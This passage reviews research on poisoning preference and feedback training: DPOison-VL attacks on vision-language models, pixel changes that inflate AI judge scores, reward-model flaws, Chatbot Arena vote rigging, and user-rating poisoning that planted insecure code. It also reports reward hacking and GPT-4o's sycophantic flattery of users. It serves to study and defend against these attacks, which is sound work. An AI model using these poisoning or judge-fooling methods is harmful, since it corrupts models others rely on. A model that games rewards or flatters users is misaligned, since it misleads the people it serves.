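Jian and Yang prove a condition under which the margin must end below zero. It compares the average score of the training pairs at the start, where a pair's score is the rate at which training on it lowers the margin, with a threshold κ:

κ = (starting margin) / (number of steps × step size) + allowance for drift

The division spreads the starting margin over the whole of training. The allowance is needed because the gradients change as the model trains, so the scores at the start become less accurate. If ρ is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of clean ones, the average score is

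(clean score + ρ × poison score) / (1 + ρ)

The margin ends below zero if this average is greater than κ. When the clean score is below κ and the poison score above it, this gives a minimum poison rate:

ρ > (κ − clean score) / (poison score − κ)

For example, suppose the margin starts at 1 and training takes 1,000 steps of size 0.1. The first part of κ is then 0.01, and an allowance of 0.01 brings κ to 0.02. If the clean pairs have an average score of 0 and the poisoned pairs 1.02, the minimum is 0.02 / 1.00, or 2%. If the poisoned pairs are half as effective, with a score of 0.51, the minimum rises to 4.1%. If the poisoned pairs score 1.02 but the clean pairs counteract the attack, with a score of −0.02, the minimum is 4%. If the poison score is below κ, no number of poisoned pairs meets the condition.

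A developer cannot use this minimum as a safe limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and an attack may succeed at a much lower rate. With 2,000 training steps, for example, the first part of κ halves to 0.005 but the allowance for drift roughly doubles to 0.02, which raises the minimum to 2.5% even though the attack is no weaker. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Jian and Yang do not calculate κ for any of the models they attacked.

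In a test of the underlying approximation on the car-colour task, one step of plain gradient descent reduced the margin by about as much as the scores predicted. Under normal DPO training, the highest-scoring pairs brought the margin close to zero after two passes through the data. In the main experiment, two passes made the model give the wrong colour for about two-thirds of new red cars, so an attack can do a lot of damage before the average preference has clearly reversed.

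### What the attack achieved

The experiments used four models: Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with 1 and 8 billion. In the three tasks, the attacker wanted the trained model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, call red cars blue, and call red traffic lights green.

The clean dataset had 12,283 pairs, so a 2% poison rate means adding about 246. Of the clean pairs, 7,111 were yes/no questions about objects in a picture and 5,172 compared descriptions of a picture. None were built around who a person is or what colour a car is, so few could have competed directly with the attacker's pairs, which may have made the attack easier.

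The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, each measured on 200 new photographs and averaged over three training runs.

| Pairs added to the clean data | Politician's identity (2%) | Car colour (5%) | Traffic-light colour (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct labels, random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct labels, feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
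| Correct labels, gradient alignment, random choice of pairs | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| DPOison-VL in full | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Flipped labels, unaltered pictures | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Gradient alignment accounts for most of the effect, and choosing the highest-scoring pairs adds 6 or 7 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, 98% success with 2% poisoned data, comes from the traffic-light task. The car-colour attack was less successful even though it used 2.5 times as many poisoned pairs.

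Plain label flipping worked about as well as Jian and Yang's attack. They point out that their attack did better on car colour, but the 2.5-percentage-point difference is five photographs out of 200, which could easily be chance. An attacker who controls the labels therefore gains little from altering pictures, apart from being harder to detect.

An AI judge, GPT-6-luna, decided whether each answer was a success. Jian and Yang also read the answers, and the success rates they found were within 2.5 points of the judge's. The judge also assessed whether the altered pictures still showed the same thing as the originals. Unlike Duan and colleagues, Jian and Yang did not run a blind study with annotators, although both studies used a pixel limit of 8 and annotators only have to recognise a blue car.

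The attack held up reasonably well when the researchers changed the conditions. Across three wordings of the question about the politician, success varied by at most 8.5 points. At a poison rate of 8%, the attack lasted through five passes of training, though its success on car colour declined somewhat after the second.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

Jian and Yang also report clean accuracy, which stayed high at 86.0% for the politician, 97.8% for cars and 97.2% for traffic lights, compared with 88.5%, 90.0% and 90.2% after training on clean data alone. But they measured it only on photographs of Biden, blue cars and green lights, for which the attacker's preferred answer is correct, so a model that called every car blue would score 100% on both clean accuracy and attack success.

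These figures therefore can't distinguish a model that confuses red cars with blue ones from a model whose answers no longer depend on a car's colour. The increase in accuracy for cars and traffic lights is what one would expect if the poisoned pairs had only made "blue" and "green" more common answers. White and yellow cars would have been a better test.

The traffic-light attack at 2% barely lowered the model's scores on two general tests of visual question answering. The score fell from 37.9% to 37.8% on VizWiz, which uses questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and from 57.6% to 56.9% on GQA, which covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Few of those questions can concern the colour of a traffic light, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably release the poisoned model.

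### Other models and a persuasion task

A larger model was not reliably safer. With 5% poisoned pairs, the car-colour attack succeeded 86.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B and 66.5% of the time on the 2-billion-parameter version, but the traffic-light attack worked better on the smaller model. Fu and colleagues found similarly uneven results among text models.

In all these tests, the attacker altered the pictures using the same model that the developer then trained. Jian and Yang also trained the other three models on pictures they had altered for Qwen3-VL-2B:

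| Model trained | Politician's identity | Car colour | Traffic-light colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

Training on the same pairs with unaltered pictures never produced a success rate above 0.5%, so the pixel changes must have caused the effect. This is a better control than training on clean data alone because it rules out the questions and answers as the cause.

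An attacker who guesses the wrong model therefore loses much but not all of the attack's strength. The attack transferred best to InternVL3.5-1B, which belongs to a different family from the model used to alter the pictures. Choosing an unusual starting model may not prevent the attack, and keeping the choice secret may help less than it seems.

In another task in the appendix, the attacker wants the model to describe junk food as healthy, which requires more than one wrong word. With 2% poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of test pictures for Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% for InternVL3.5-8B. With 5%, the rates were 97.5%, 98.0% and 73.5%.

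These results suggest that the attack is not limited to swapping names and colours, but they lack a comparison with unpoisoned models, which may already be inclined towards the attacker's answer. In *Shadowcast*, an earlier poisoning study that introduced the junk-food task, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024; a different Xu from the ImageReward and Qwen studies') also tried to make a model describe video games as good for physical health. The unpoisoned model already did so for about half of the test pictures.

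### Why feature collision failed

The most puzzling result is that feature collision, which makes an encoder represent one picture like another, succeeded at most 12.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B. Duan and colleagues had already used it to poison image generators with the same pixel limit and a poison rate of 2%.

Feature collision worked on a vision-language model in *Shadowcast*, so the conflicting results do not simply reflect a difference between image generators and vision-language models. Xu and colleagues altered pictures of Biden so that the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, represented them like pictures of Trump. They paired the altered pictures with text about Biden and mixed these examples into 3,500 image descriptions used for supervised fine-tuning. Jian and Yang took the pictures for their identity task from this study.

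| | Duan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, *Shadowcast* | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL-2B |
| Role of the altered picture | Example of a good output | Input | Input |
| Training | DPO (also GRPO) | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| Poison rate | 2% | Above 1.4% | 2% or 5% |
| Success of feature collision | 16% to 97% with DPO | Over 95% for Trump as Biden; over 80% for a car's warning lights | 2% to 12.5% |

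Jian and Yang suggest that feature collision works better on classification than on preference training because answers carry finer distinctions of meaning than class labels. This is probably not the whole explanation. With a frozen encoder, a perfect collision would be equivalent to flipping the label, and their label-flipping attack succeeded 64.0% to 98.5% of the time with the same model and the same kinds of answers. It is therefore likely that the collisions were far from exact or that the encoder changed during training.

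Inexact collisions could have several causes, none of which these studies tested on Qwen3-VL. One may be too few rounds of adjustment per picture. Xu and colleagues used 2,000, while Jian and Yang used 200 for DPOison-VL and do not report the number for the feature-collision baseline. If the baseline also used 200, more rounds might have made it stronger.

They also don't report how close the features came. Duan and colleagues measured the remaining distance for their reward model. It dropped sharply and then levelled off at a pixel limit of about 8, where the attack was also most effective. Repeating this measurement on Qwen3-VL-2B would be an easy first check.

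A second possible cause is that feature collision uses the pixel changes inefficiently. To match a photograph of a red car, the changes have to match the road, the trees and the angle of the car as well as its colour. Gradient alignment can concentrate the changes on whatever affects the answer. This might explain why colour was especially difficult for feature collision, but not why the identity attack worked so much better on LLaVA-1.5.

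The encoder may also have changed. *Shadowcast* kept it frozen. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes feature collision as well suited to fine-tuning a pretrained model, but in classifier tests by Shafahi and colleagues, feature collision became much less reliable once training updated every layer. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a later attack on classifiers, matches features at several layers at once to counter this.

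Jian and Yang used LoRA, which trains small sets of added parameters, but do not say whether any of those parameters were in the visual encoder. LoRA alone can't explain the failure, since Xu and colleagues also used it.

The role of the picture could also matter. In DPO for an image generator, the altered picture is an example of what to produce, so features that only partly resemble strawberries may still make the generator more likely to draw them. In a vision-language model, an altered picture of a blue car that the encoder still represents as mostly blue agrees with its correct label. The model can fit that pair by becoming more confident about blue cars, without changing its answer for red ones. A partial collision would then be much less useful to the attacker, but this hypothesis would need to be tested.

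Feature collision failed on Qwen3-VL-2B, but this is weak evidence that a vision-language model is safe. Jian and Yang poisoned the same model with a different method, and feature collision might have worked better with more effort.

### What the attacker needs

DPOison-VL requires the attacker to know more than feature collision does, because gradient alignment uses the parameters of the whole starting model, not just the visual encoder. If a company starts from a private model, an outsider could not compute these gradients directly and would have to rely on the attack transferring from another model.

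The attacker must also control complete pairs. Jian and Yang generated the answers with the starting model and matched each altered picture with a rejected answer written for a different photograph. A developer who accepted only the pictures and generated new answers would break up those pairs. Jian and Yang prepared some of their clean data in roughly this way, sampling five descriptions per image and having a reward model choose the best and worst. They did not test whether the attack still works when a developer does the same with the poisoned pictures.

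The experiments so far cover narrow tasks, mostly with one question and one answer swapped for another. One research group ran all of them, using standard DPO with LoRA on models of at most 8 billion parameters. Results could differ with larger models, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The gap between *Shadowcast* and the feature-collision baseline shows how much such details can matter.

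## Experiments on reward models and AI judges that were not poisoned

A reward model or AI judge trained on unpoisoned data may still overrate some images and texts, and an attacker can exploit these errors without adding false preference pairs. Researchers have looked for such errors by altering images and by training models to raise the scores their outputs receive.

### How AI judges score a picture

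VQAScore uses the simple method described earlier, in which the score is the probability that the model answers "yes" to one question, such as "Does this figure show a cat reading a newspaper?" A probability of 0.63 becomes a score of 63 out of 100.

Another method splits the prompt into many small questions, such as "Is there a cat?", "Is there a newspaper?" and "Is the cat reading it?" The judge answers each one and a formula combines the answers into a score, so two yes answers out of three might give 67. DSG uses only yes/no questions, while TIFA also uses multiple-choice ones. The yes/no scorer that Ban and colleagues used to train their generator is of this type.

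Developers can also tell the judge to write a rating, with or without an explanation, as VIEScore and T2I-CompBench++ do. Any small change to the picture can shift a probability, but it may leave a written rating unchanged because the rating usually takes one of a few values. Written ratings might therefore be harder to inflate.

### Changes that people overlook

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods using their RobustMLLMJudge test framework (a different Wang from the RankPoison and Pref-GRPO studies'). They took 750 DALL-E 3 images and their prompts from the GenAI-Bench collection and used two public models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the judges.

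The attacker in this study can change only the picture, and can shift each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the same limit that Jian and Yang used. The attacker knows the prompt and the judge's instructions but can't change them, and in the main tests also has the judge's parameters. The attack adjusts the pixels so that the judge's model treats the picture more like one that deserves a high score.

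The table shows the average rise in points out of 100. For the last three columns, the researchers altered the pictures using the 7B model and then showed them to a judge whose parameters they had not used.

| Judging method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" (VQAScore) | 35.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 11.4 | not tested |
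| Small questions (DSG) | 10.7 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 | not tested |
| Small questions (TIFA) | 9.2 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 4.7 | not tested |
| Written rating (VIEScore) | 0.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Written rating (T2I-CompBench++) | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Written rating (a prompt from an earlier study) | 3.5 | 13.0 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fit the expectation about written ratings. Its VQAScore rose from 63.0 to 98.6, which is 96% of the way to a perfect score, while its written ratings moved only 7% to 26% of the way. But on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack moved scores 55% to 81% of the way with every scoring method, so asking for a written rating is not a reliable defence. The comparison also put VQAScore and DSG at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues designed the attack around them.

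Random noise changed the average scores of the two 7B judges by at most 0.8 points, so the large rises must come from the deliberate changes. It is less clear how many correct judgments became wrong, because the study has no human ratings to compare the scores with. Scores of 63 and 99 can't both be right for a picture that looks the same each time, but some of the original scores may have been too low.

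The attack was weaker against most judges whose parameters the researchers hadn't used, but it still worked on larger models from the same family. Wang and colleagues describe the transfer to GPT-5 as robust, yet no rating rose by more than 0.7 points. Noise alone had raised one of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's ratings by 0.8 points, and the researchers did not report a noise test on GPT-5. The figures therefore give no good reason to think that the attack deceived GPT-5. The risk is greater for developers who use a public model as a judge, as the *SaFeR-ToolKit* team did.

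### Changes that anyone can see

Some manipulations require no knowledge of the judge's parameters. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRAME, a test set built from 500 DALL-E 3 pictures of people, animals, illustrations, and indoor and outdoor scenes. Many are meant to miss part of the prompt, for example by showing four flamingos instead of three. Human annotators' scores for them ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 2.57.

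The researchers then tried eight manipulations, which they call visual biases. They brightened the pictures, adjusted the mid-tones, added black borders, drew boxes around objects, and applied a beauty filter to people. They also wrote a keyword from the prompt, the whole prompt, or the words "Reference Image" on the pictures. Eight models, including four from OpenAI, judged the results.

Writing the whole prompt on the picture raised every judge's average score in every category, by 4% to 7% for GPT-4.1 and by 39% to 110% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. These percentages can make a small change look large because the judges gave the original pictures low scores. GPT-4.1's increase was about a tenth of a point. Drawing boxes around the animals raised GPT-4o's average score for animals by 78%, but only from 0.67 to 1.19.

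The other manipulations had mixed effects. Boxes lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's scores for animals by 7%, and the beauty filter raised the scores given by four judges and lowered those given by the other four. Hwang and colleagues count a manipulation as successful if the average score rises at all. By that standard, GPT-4o was deceived in 23 of 34 combinations of manipulation and category, but about 17 would be expected to meet it by chance if the manipulations had no effect. Their claim that judges consistently inflate scores is well supported for the written prompt but much less for the other manipulations.

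They also tried two corrective prompts on GPT-4.1-mini, one telling the judge to ignore superficial changes that don't affect how well the picture matches its prompt, and the other asking it to reason step by step. The researchers describe both as partly effective, but averaged over the seven manipulations in this test, scores rose by 5.2% with the ordinary prompt, 5.4% with the instruction to ignore superficial changes and 5.3% with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the effect of black borders from 10.4% to 7.4%, but it also caused boxes to raise scores by 4.1% instead of lowering them by 1.0%.

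Another of their tests is more relevant to training because preference pairs depend on comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini compare each picture with a second one generated in the same way, and showed it every pair in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers manipulated the first set, it won more often than the second in all four. Two sets made in the same way should be closely matched, so even a small effect could have changed which set won more often.

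The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of text on pictures. Like Hwang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues laid the prompt over their pictures. They also used the same rating prompt and judge, LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its average score fell by 0.6 points out of 100. Their text was translucent, which may have weakened the effect. Another possibility is that the text mainly raises the scores of bad pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B had already given the GenAI-Bench pictures about 80 out of 100, whereas many FRAME pictures did not match their prompts, so their scores had more room to rise. If so, tests on good pictures will underestimate the problem.

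### When training finds the flaws

Reward hacking can expose a scorer's weaknesses even without an attacker. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how it affected the scores and quality of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. They used Flow-GRPO to train the generator against PickScore and, separately, against a program that reads text in pictures. Twelve expert evaluators then compared pictures from each trained generator with those from the original, using 100 prompts for each scorer.

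Training raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.12 is a prediction that people will prefer the trained generator's picture about 75% of the time. Yet the evaluators rated image quality lower than before. They rated beauty and agreement with the prompt separately, so this does not show that they preferred the old pictures overall.

When the generator was trained on the text-reading score, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, while both beauty and image quality fell. The generator may really have become much better at writing legible text, so the score was not necessarily wrong. But the score measured only the text, so training did not reward preserving anything else in the picture.

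A score from a text-reading program can also be wrong about the text itself. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), a generator learned to draw several small copies of a letter instead of one large one because the program rewarded them. The researchers had to add a penalty for extra characters. Nobody had designed this trick, but an attacker could have used it to deceive the same program.

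Penalizing the generator for moving away from its starting point helps, but it also reduces the gains from training. When Mao and colleagues added the usual penalty, PickScore reached only 21.84 and text accuracy 0.80. The generator kept about an eighth of the PickScore gain and two-thirds of the text accuracy gain it had made without the penalty. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, had found that a well-chosen penalty slowed the rise in reward but did not limit it. The two results are compatible if the penalty in the newer experiment was too strong or the training too short.

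*ROCM* (2025) shows the trade-off on another type of image generator. As the researchers weakened the penalty, people's actual preference for the pictures rose, then fell. Stopping at the peak avoids the worst damage, but the scorer keeps its flaws, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out.

A developer also has to notice falling quality, which a second scorer may not reveal. *Follow-Your-Preference* trained models that fill in missing parts of pictures, using pairs chosen by different reward models. The model trained on HPSv2's choices did better than most of the others when public reward models scored the results. GPT-4's evaluation matched this result for one of the two base models, but for the other it clearly favoured the model trained on PickScore's choices. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many other scorers. If they are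 right, high scores from several public reward models are weaker evidence of quality than they seem.

### A different flaw in each of three large reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) deliberately searched text reward models for flaws that ordinary training finds only by accident. Its method, Adv-RM, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. Such disagreement suggests that the first model is wrong, but the search will miss any flaw that both models share.

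The experiments tested three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the planted answer to another answer that human annotators judged to be better. Four annotators assessed 50 examples for each method.

| Reward model | What it overrated | Success of the deliberate search | Success after excessive ordinary training |
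|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

For the last column, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model for three times as long as it took to get the best results. In a related test with a simulated human, such a policy often still gave good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So a reward model can have a serious flaw that ordinary training rarely reaches but that an attacker who searches for it is much more likely to find.

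The flaws were mostly specific to one model. Attacks on either Nemotron model did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. An attacker would therefore have to know which reward model a developer uses, or at least be able to obtain many scores from it. The search does not require the model's parameters.

An AI judge was not always a good check on these reward models. Annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but the judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24%. The judge had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order, so it may have failed to confirm some attacks because its answers were inconsistent. Still, it confirmed 99% and 82% of the attacks on the other two reward models. The judge and the Nemotron reward model both come from the Llama family, and they may both fail to penalize gibberish.

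### From a raised score to a changed model

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues trained a generator on the inflated scores, although both warn that such scores could corrupt training. Fooling a judge leads to a compromised model only if several other things also happen.

First, the manipulated picture has to reach the judge. This is hard for an outsider to arrange if the judge scores only pictures that the developer's generator has just produced.

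To matter, a higher score also has to change how the picture compares with others. Suppose the attacker's picture would score 80 without the attack and its rival 88. A rise of 13 points, as on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would make the attacker's picture win, but the rises on GPT-5 would be too small. Raising both scores by 13 points would not change the order. Similarly, GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so adding the same bonus to every picture in the group has no effect.

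Finally, training on the chosen picture has to change the generator in the way the attacker wants. An overrated picture of an ordinary cat mostly trains it to draw ordinary cats. To make it draw strawberries, the attacker could submit pictures that visibly contain strawberries, altered so that the judge prefers them. The resulting pairs would be much like those in a label-controlled attack, except that the labels would come from a manipulated judge instead of a dishonest annotator.

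The clean-label version of BadReward may work without deceiving the judge. A judge that ignores small pixel changes might well choose the altered pictures for their quality, as human annotators did, though Duan and colleagues did not test this. Robustness to inflated scores would then not protect against the attack, because the alteration targets the encoder of the model that trains on the pairs.

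The closest evidence on training comes from two experiments on text models. Entezami and Naseh showed that false preferences about one topic can change a policy, but they flipped the labels themselves rather than deceiving a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge supplied the rewards and there was no attacker. With ordinary training, the reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure these changes. A judge's mistakes can therefore damage a policy even without an attacker, but the experiment does not show whether an attacker could control what damage they do.

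A fairly simple, direct test would be to have one AI judge label a set of picture pairs twice, with and without the attacker's alterations, and train a generator on each version. If the generator trained on the altered version produced the attacker's concept much more often, the inflated scores would have compromised it.

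## Evidence from public voting, user ratings and annotation work

Outside the laboratory, an attacker needs a way to get false feedback into training, such as a voting site, a rating button or a job as an annotator. The evidence on these channels is less complete than the laboratory evidence, and most of it is about text models.

### Rigging a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as a developer does when training a reward model, and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how far a dishonest voter could raise one model's ranking. They added rigged votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129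 models, instead of voting on the live site.

The obvious way to raise a target model's ranking is to recognise its answers and always vote for them. But the site had more than 190 models, so each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. Min and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that gaining a single place this way takes more than 10,000 comparisons, most of which don't involve the target.

Rigging votes on other models is more efficient, because a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. One way to approximate the effect of a single vote is the Elo formula, familiar from chess:

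new score = old score + μ × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and μ scales the change in score. Suppose the target is two points behind model B, and B meets a weak model that it should beat 90% of the time. With μ = 4, a vote for B adds 0.4 to its score. A vote for the weak model subtracts 3.6 from B's score, which puts the target ahead of B even though nobody voted on the target. One vote would matter much less on the real Chatbot Arena, which calculates the scores from all the votes together.

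An attacker who knew which models were competing and cast 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model about 10 places on average when rigging every comparison, but only 4 when rigging just the comparisons that included the target. The table shows how many places a target starting in 92nd gained under conditions less favourable to the attacker.

| Condition | Rigging only the target's comparisons (best result) | Rigging every comparison |
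|---|---|---|
| Attacker cannot identify the models in half of the comparisons | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 to 6 |
| Other users cast 100,000 votes at the same time | 4 | 8 to 10 |
| Site discards unlikely results | 4 | 6 to 7 |

The attacker has to guess which models wrote the answers. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. It also identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers collected from three models on the real site, though half of those answers were to prompts from its training data. In a simulation with the 25 models, rigging every comparison raised the target model three to five places on average.

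According to the abstract, hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. The main results use 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.2% of the historical total. Both figures are plausible, because neighbouring models often have almost equal scores, so moving up one or two places may take few votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and found that fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could move many of the models up two or three places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest.

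### Countermeasures on voting sites

Min and colleagues first tried suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, in which the voter abstains whenever the target is absent. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns also caught one of the stronger attacks, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes honestly, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.

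They also tried discarding a vote if past results gave its winner less than a 30% chance. That still left a gain of six or seven places, and such a filter also discards honest votes. If B beats C 75% of the time, a quarter of the honest votes on that pair go to C, and the filter discards all of them.

These tests replay old votes and leave out some of Chatbot Arena's protections, such as daily limits on votes from one IP address, so they can't show how many rigged votes the live site would stop. The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the problem in September 2024.

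A filter for dishonest votes would also miss what Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting. The voter picks prompts in an area where the target model is strong, such as a particular language, and then votes for the better answer. The method resembles a clean-label attack because the votes are honest, and it works without identifying the models.

The researchers also raised a model's ranking by adding copies of a competitor that did badly against that model but well against its rivals. Each of their methods lifted some models by at least 15 places, and together the methods lifted one by up to 45. But the voting and prompting attacks could use up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the dataset.

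### Image leaderboards

The closest equivalent study for images covers the first step, recognising the models. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, 2026) studied 22 image generators using 280 prompts from a popular leaderboard. For each prompt, they made 30 images with every generator, ran them through a public encoder, and averaged the outputs for each generator. They then matched an unknown image to the generator with the nearest average.

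The method identified the right generator 91% of the time, compared with 4.5% by guessing. It works without training or control over the prompt, but it requires 660 reference images per prompt, which an attacker could reuse whenever that prompt came up again.

Naseh and colleagues' result removes one obstacle to rigging image votes, but it does not show how far such votes would move a ranking. The arithmetic for text leaderboards should also apply to any image leaderboard that uses Bradley–Terry scores.

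Rigged votes that change a ranking affect a model only if a developer trains on them. Twenty thousand rigged votes would be 0.4% of the 5 million that Ban and colleagues used. Votes cast to raise a generator's ranking would also be spread over many subjects, and a reward model receives the two images without the generators' names. It might learn to favour that generator's general style, but it would be unlikely to learn to favour strawberries when a prompt asks for fruit.

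To plant that association, an attacker would have to concentrate on prompts that mention fruit. Most image leaderboards don't let visitors choose the prompts, so the attacker would have to wait for suitable ones. Sites that let visitors choose are more exposed to this attack.

### What one user's ratings can do

A rating button inside a product gives its users more control, because they also write the prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a study led from MIT, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered a single user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one. The random choice matters because, as with GRPO, training gains little from an output that the model always or never produces.

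The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small public language model, and KTO, a training method that learns from positive or negative ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training ratings, and the rest came from a public preference dataset, which represented other users' feedback.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's answer chosen in a two-option test | Effect on free answers |
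|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal called a wag | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | None at ordinary volumes |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | None at ordinary volumes |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | Appeared in 60% of solutions |

The two-option test probably overstates how well the attack works because, like the attacker's prompts, it presents the model with the false statement and has it choose. When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model answered from its earlier knowledge, even when as many as 2,000 of the 5,000 training ratings were poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

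The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in ordinary answers after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. Anime-style cats were difficult to plant in Duan and colleagues' image experiments, which is consistent with this explanation.

The researchers also conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This makes sense if ordinary ratings rarely concern the attacker's topic, since they then wouldn't contradict the attack. But 10,000 ratings is a small number for a popular service, and the result comes from the two-option test.

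The researchers assembled the training set themselves, so it included every poisoned rating, whereas a company running a deployed service could limit how many ratings it uses from one account or remove near-identical prompts. The training method also matters. With DPO, the attack reached only about 11% in the two-option test and 5% in free answers, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the effect as comparable to KTO's. The researchers could not train GPT-5, but they checked that it would follow the instruction to choose at random, and it gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. An image service with a rating button gives attackers a similar opportunity, but this study did not test one.

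### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

User ratings have contributed to an unwanted change in a major product, with no attacker involved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

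In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

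OpenAI's update passed most of its tests. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a small group of users liked the update in a trial. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the training, so a planted behaviour that users enjoy could pass such a trial too.

The episode confirms that public ratings can be used to train a widely used model. It is weaker evidence that a few attackers could steer one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many honest people like agreeable answers, whereas few would share an attacker's preference for strawberries. Neither account gives the number of ratings used or explains how OpenAI screened them for manipulation.

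### Annotators who hand the work to AI

Some annotators who are paid for their own judgment ask a chatbot instead. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had been fired for using AI, and one contractor shared what they said was their own termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

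An internal document obtained by Cox bars reviewers from using AI-detection tools, which it describes as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these clues depend on writing, and someone who only clicks on the better of two images leaves little evidence except their speed. Delegating the work to AI is therefore probably harder to catch in image-preference data.

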